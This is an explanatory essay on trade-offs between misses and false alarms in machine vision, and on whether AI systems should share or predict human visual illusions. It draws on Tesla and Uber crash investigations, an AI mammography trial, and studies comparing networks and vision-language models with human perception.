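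It is too early to conclude that cameras alone are inadequate. Nine crashes among millions of cars may be a low rate, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect. But there may have been more than nine. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, and Electrek reports that the agency is examining six more incidents. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that this stage often comes just before a recall.

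On 2 July 2026, the date of the letter, the same regulator closed an inquiry into the opposite error, needless braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard. The detection example supports treating needless braking more leniently than missed obstacles when misses do far more harm, provided that needless braking really does little.

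### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

A better detector can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans, sending some to two radiologists and the rest to one.

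Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got a negative result. Moving a threshold could not have produced this improvement, because a threshold that caught more cancers would also have raised more false alarms. If the scores follow two bell-shaped curves like those in the detection example, the distance between the curves grew from about 2.8 standard deviations without AI to 3.0 with it.

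The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because such trials can't count cancers that no one has found. They count as misses only interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates and the percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So for every 1,000 women, AI found about 1.4 more cancers but prevented at most about 0.2 interval cancers. Finding the other extra cancers early is valuable if they would have appeared at a later screening, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if they would have grown too slowly to ever cause harm.

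Even with this uncertainty, the case for using the system is strong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, the system reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. AI-supported screening still misses about one cancer in five, but the alternative, reading by two radiologists, misses about one in four.

### Turing and Gigerenzer on useful errors

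Some writers make a more general claim, that an intelligent system has to make errors. Alan Turing argued this in a 1947 lecture on an early computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, in response to an objection from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof and eventually reach an answer.

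Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its designers could let it sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer, and mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques. He concluded that if people expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems don't limit how much intelligence it can show if it isn't expected to be infallible.

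The theorems don't apply directly to vision. They concern questions that have a definite answer which no single procedure will always reach, whereas with a muddy number plate the information is missing. The theorems also allow a machine that never errs, as long as it sometimes stays silent. Vision systems face the same choice between silence and occasional mistakes. That choice is easier in mathematics, where someone can check a proof before relying on it, than in driving, where a car has to decide whether to brake before it can check that an obstacle is real.

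The psychologist Gigerenzer (2005), in *I Think, Therefore I Err*, applies the idea to perception. He calls an error "good" if a person is better off making it because it helps them reach a goal sooner or at all. For example, a three-year-old who says "I gived" has applied the regular rule to an irregular verb. A child who used only words she had heard would avoid this mistake but be very slow to learn to speak. By contrast, adding 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5 is a blunder, and nobody would be worse off without it.

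Gigerenzer counts visual illusions as good errors. His example is a page of shaded dots. Dots with the shading at the top look like hollows, those with the shading at the bottom look like bumps, and turning the page upside down swaps them. The brain assumes a single light source overhead, which was true of the sun and moon and is still true of most lamps. He concludes that a perceptual system without errors would not be intelligent, since it would report only what reaches the eye. In Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), he compares such a system to a person who never speaks for fear of making a mistake.

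This is right about the need to guess, but guessing doesn't have to lead to errors. A guess fails only if the assumption behind it is sometimes false. A robot in a warehouse where every lamp hangs from the ceiling could use the same rule for years without a mistake, and a robot with lidar could measure the dots and find that the page is flat. Both would still rely on more than their cameras record.

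The word "good" also describes the policy better than the error. A child who says "I gived" may hear the right form and learn from it, so that mistake can itself be useful. But Gigerenzer describes the bets behind illusions as "virtually incorrigible", so people learn nothing when those bets turn out wrong. A robot that steps over an imaginary bump benefits only from the rule that caused the mistake, and a rule that kept the benefit without the mistake would be better. Whether an error is good therefore depends on what else the designer could have built.

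### Who pays, and how badly

Adding up the harm from errors over all cases hides who suffers it. Passengers in a self-driving car feel most of the false alarms, while misses may harm people outside the car who never agreed to the risk. A company that sets the threshold to please its customers will tend to make cars that brake too little. In Tempe, the software handled people on crosswalks better than people away from them. If most pedestrians used crosswalks, an average over all of them would not have revealed this difference.

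Patients can differ in the same way. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, the Swedish screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it. AI helped these women more than most, but screening with AI still missed 29% of their cancers, compared with about 20% for all women. If they know only the overall figure, they may trust a negative result too much.

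The average number of accidents can also be the same for many small accidents as for one disaster. Suppose a million cars run the same software, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on any given day. If the crashes are independent, there will be about one a day. If a hidden flaw instead makes all the cars crash together on one day in a million, the average is still one a day, but no hospital system could cope with that day's injuries. Human drivers make many more kinds of mistakes, and they rarely make the same one at the same moment. A fleet therefore needs a limit on how many cars could crash in a single day as well as on the average, along with software updates that go to a few cars before the rest.

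An attacker can undermine the calculation. The detection example assumes that obstacles turn up by chance, so a miss that happens once in 10,000 stretches of road stays rare. Someone who finds out how to cause that miss can repeat it at every junction. A toll operator might still accept the risk, because it loses only one toll each time a camera is fooled. The designer of a car or a face-recognition lock should assume that someone will look for the worst case.

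### Faults that pass for trade-offs

The most practical objection is that manufacturers can use "some errors are unavoidable" to excuse almost any particular mistake, because the claim is true of nearly every vision system. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep a record of an object's path when the object's label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. Uber could make these changes within the existing design, so the faults had not been necessary for the system to see well. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to its visibility warning might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. For the other six, the company would need another remedy, which might have to be another sensor.

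With a given detector, reducing misses means accepting more false alarms, but a better detector can reduce both. If better training or a second sensor moved the two curves in the detection example from three to four standard deviations apart, the cautious car would make about 2 misses and 227 false alarms, instead of 7 and 670. A manufacturer may therefore be right that fewer misses would mean more false alarms in its present system, but that doesn't justify keeping the system if a better one is possible. The mammography trial is a useful model because it compared the new system with what patients would otherwise have had, on the same kinds of cases, and counted both types of error.

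## Whether machines should share human illusions

A designer might also want a machine to make certain errors because people make them. Suppose two red circles of equal size lie on a table, the left one among small black circles and the right one among large black circles. The left red circle looks larger to most people, an effect called the Ebbinghaus illusion. If someone asks for "the larger red circle", a robot that only measures the circles won't find one. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, use a figure like this to argue that a machine with human-like illusions could work out which circle the speaker means.

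Some evidence suggests that models can share human illusions. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested four early vision-language models on illusions. The models' answers to questions mostly differed from people's. Their choices were much closer to people's when they had to locate the object a phrase referred to, especially in the larger models.

Shared errors might also make a machine predictable, but only if people know they make those errors. A crane operator knows that distances are hard to judge at dusk and would expect a machine to have trouble then too, whereas nobody would guess that a faint pattern can make a machine mistake a panda for a gibbon. Someone who misjudges the red discs usually doesn't realize it, and would take a machine's identical mistake as confirmation.

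### Illusions as signs of useful computation

The vision scientist Thomas Serre gives a different reason in Brown University's *Brown researchers teach computers to see optical illusions* (2018), where he calls illusions "not a bug but a feature" of a system that is very good at everyday vision. His group later tested the idea on the tilt illusion, in which a patch of stripes appears to tilt away from surrounding stripes of similar orientation, but towards them when the orientations differ more.

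Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection*, built γ-Net, a network whose units repeatedly suppress or strengthen one another's activity, as cells in the visual cortex do. They trained it to trace the outlines of objects in photographs, and it acquired the tilt illusion. When they corrected the illusion, the network traced outlines less accurately because it favoured local edges over the boundaries of objects.

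This is good evidence that the illusion and the skill at tracing outlines share a mechanism in γ-Net, but other mechanisms can produce the skill. A leading network without the illusion traced outlines about as well when both networks learned from the full set of photographs plus altered copies. γ-Net outperformed that network without the altered copies, including when trained on only 5% or 10% of the photographs. Its circuit therefore helps most when data are scarce. A designer who wants that benefit should copy the circuit and accept the illusion, since training a network to misjudge stripes would not necessarily teach it to find outlines. Serre also hoped that systems sensitive to context would be harder to fool with stickers on stop signs, but the 2018 study did not test such attacks.

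Yang and colleagues give an example from radiology. Where a light grey region meets a darker one, people see thin bands, called Mach bands, that exaggerate the difference. Radiologists benefit without noticing, because the bands make faint lesions easier to spot. Their survey suggests that AI might gain from something similar. Unlike a radiologist, a program can exaggerate the edges in one copy of a scan to search for lesions and keep the original values for measuring them.

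### The motion aftereffect in people, monkeys and networks

After watching a waterfall for a while, people see the still rocks beside it drift upwards. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* explains that cells responding to downward motion become less sensitive, which leaves them at a disadvantage to the other cells. This motion aftereffect can also shift where a still object seems to be. A team at York University in Canada used this shift to compare brains with networks in a 2026 study in Current Biology.

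Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, used 40 pictures, each showing an object such as a bear or a chair on a natural background. Twenty-two online participants watched stripes drift right, 22 others watched them drift left, and 35 saw no stripes. The stripes drifted for 30 seconds, then for 3 more seconds before each picture. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants clicked where the centre of the object had been.

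Compared with the group that saw no stripes, people placed the objects 0.20 degrees further left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees further right after leftward motion. The total difference of 0.33 degrees is about two-thirds the width of the full moon. The statistical tests compared pictures rather than participants, so a group that happened to click slightly to one side could account for part of the difference. But the shifts went in the expected directions, and vertical positions did not change.

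The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which helps recognize objects, in two macaques that viewed the same pictures. They fitted a simple readout to estimate an object's position from neural activity recorded without moving stripes, then applied it unchanged to activity recorded after the animals had watched moving stripes. The estimates moved 0.71 degrees left after rightward motion. After leftward motion they moved 0.14 degrees right, which could be chance, so almost all the evidence from the monkeys comes from rightward motion. The monkeys also never reported where they saw the objects.

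The table shows the average position after leftward motion minus the average after rightward motion. A positive number means the shift is in the same direction as in humans.

| | Difference in position |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, an image network with feedback | −0.002° |
| Five ordinary image networks with simulated fatigue | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |

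The five ordinary networks process each picture separately, so they can't have an aftereffect unless someone adds a memory of earlier input. Yakubovskaya and her colleagues made the units' responses weaken during the moving stripes, at rates taken from the monkeys' neurons, but this hardly changed the networks' estimates. SlowFast, which combines information over time, showed a shift only about a seventeenth the size of the human one, though it varied so little between pictures that it is probably real. An earlier conference poster from the same group, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported a bias in SlowFast "similar" to the monkeys', so SlowFast's result may depend on details of the test.

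The team produced the shift in three networks by altering their activity the way the stripes had altered the activity of the monkeys' neurons. This shows that the networks can represent the shift, though the alteration came from neurons that already showed the shift.

Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which carries the university's announcement, treats the networks' lack of the effect as a defect and says that AI needs history-dependent perception to work safely alongside people. The study did not test this claim, because no participant worked with a machine. The objects had not moved, so the networks' unchanged estimates were correct. If a robot had the human shift of 0.20 degrees after watching a conveyor belt move to the right, it would reach 3.5 millimetres to the left of a bolt one metre away.

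The missing aftereffect could still mean that the networks lack something useful. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* argues that constant adjustment to recent input could help machines cope when their surroundings change, and that the aftereffect is a drawback of this adjustment. The York experiments don't show whether the benefit outweighs the drawback, because they include no task on which adaptation could have improved a network's performance. A better test would add adaptation to a network and measure its accuracy as the light or the traffic changes.

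*Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026) describes a clearer defect. Video networks could follow motion in natural clips but failed when the researchers removed the objects' appearance and left only the motion. Neurons in macaque IT cortex can still use that motion. A machine with this weakness might miss a camouflaged animal that only its movement gives away, which would be a fault whether or not the machine had the aftereffect.

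### Instruments and second opinions

The strongest reason against giving machines human-like illusions is that people often use machines to find out what their own eyes can't tell them. Yang and colleagues note that illusions can distort a witness's testimony about distance, lighting or motion. A program that estimated the distance from a video would help the court only if it didn't make the same mistake as the witness. Shared illusions would also weaken human supervision of machines, because a person and a machine that err on the same scenes can't catch each other's errors.

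Watanabe and colleagues raise this concern about VLMs in medicine, manufacturing and measurement after finding that five models misjudged which dot a slanted line would hit. The error can also affect what a system does. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to draw a star on the dot the line would hit, it put the star near the sixth dot instead of the first. An engineer who checked that drawing by eye might well approve it, since most people also choose a dot that is too low.

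### Reporting the fact and predicting the appearance

A machine doesn't need to experience an illusion to understand someone who does. Shinozaki and colleagues point out that it could instead learn how figures look to people. If asked about the red discs, such a system would report that they are the same size and that the left one looks larger to people.

To test whether VLMs can do this, they drew 28 genuine illusions of 14 types and 28 fake ones, in which the difference people see is real. In one fake, for example, the left disc looks larger and is larger. For each figure, they asked the VLMs what was true and, separately, how it looked. They also made control figures without the inducers.

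The table shows the share of figures for which both answers were right when the prompt included no worked example. For the models, the last two columns cover only the counterparts of genuine illusions that they had answered correctly, 21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5. The human scores use the most common answer among 52 people.

| | Genuine illusions | Fake illusions | Fake illusions without inducers |
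|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 14.3% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 60.7% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| People | 62.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Two versions of an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, got both answers right on at most 7% of the genuine illusions, so the researchers did not test them further. The fake illusions suggest that GPT-4o did not understand the figures better than people, although it seemed to on the genuine illusions, where people were often wrong about the actual colours. On the fake illusions with discs, both remaining models usually answered that one disc appeared larger but the two were actually equal, which is the textbook answer for the genuine figure.

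Memory of famous illusions may not be the only cause, because Claude 3.5 did almost as badly without the inducers. The prompt told the models to judge the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which may have suggested that the appearance was false.

Newer models separate the two questions better. In Watanabe's experiments with Claude models from 2026, the models almost never gave illusory answers when asked what "is" the case, but gave them again when asked how the figure "looks". However, those experiments included no fake illusions, so they did not repeat the test that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had failed. The models also sometimes failed to predict how a figure looks to people. In the Jastrow figure, for example, two identical curved strips look different in size, but when told the strips were equal, no model reliably chose the one that people see as larger.

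A designer could use one program to measure the scene and another to predict how it looks to people. The second program would reproduce human-like illusions, but these could not affect the first program's measurements. Yang and colleagues describe networks trained directly on people's judgements of illusions. The networks came close to the human answers, though they sometimes exaggerated the effect.

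Such a program should predict how many people will see an effect, because people differ. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines look unequal because they lie between converging rails. Shinozaki and colleagues removed their version from the test because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference. A system that predicted the textbook effect for that drawing would have been wrong about most participants.

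### Measurement, conversation and driving

A machine used for measurement should report actual sizes, unaffected by human illusions. Suppose a hospital is monitoring a small growth in a patient's lung and will operate if its diameter increases by 2 millimetres. If the growth lies among large structures on the old scan and small ones on the new scan, it may look larger to the radiologist without having grown. This is the Ebbinghaus illusion, and software that shared it would support an unnecessary operation. It could still be useful for software to predict how the growth will look to the radiologist, as a warning that a comparison by eye is likely to mislead.

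A machine that talks with people needs to know both how large objects are and how large they look to people, because the speaker's purpose determines which one matters. If two red discs are the same size but the left one looks larger, a robot asked for "the larger red circle" should hand over the left disc, because the speaker is using the words to pick it out. But if the speaker wants the larger disc to cover a hole, the robot should say that the two are equal. If the right disc is actually slightly larger but the left one still looks larger, the robot should ask which one the speaker means.

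When a car shares control with its driver, it should measure its own speed accurately and predict how the driver will misjudge it. *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* compared actual speeds in driving videos with how fast the car seemed to viewers. Viewers underestimated speed most on straight roads, for example when the car was speeding up or the road ahead was clear, and overestimated it most on curves or when the car was slowing down. The comparison used rescaled ratings, so it shows when people misjudge speed most but not by how many kilometres an hour.

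Drivers can underestimate their speed on a straight road, and a car that shared this error could warn them too late for the next bend. If the car instead predicted the error, it could warn them earlier. At 100 kilometres an hour, a warning one second earlier gives the driver about 28 more metres in which to brake.

The same prediction would help the car interpret the driver's actions. Yang and colleagues describe converging road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. If the car's vision system were subject to the same illusion, the car might also brake when its speed was already safe. If the car could predict the illusion, it could infer that the markings probably made the driver brake, and it would not need to search for a hidden obstacle.

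Predictions based on the average driver won't suit everyone. *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, a review of earlier research, links poor motion sensitivity to slower reactions to hazards and a higher crash risk. The car would therefore have to learn how its driver responds. If it got this wrong, it might give a warning too early or too late, but its measurement of its own speed would be unaffected.
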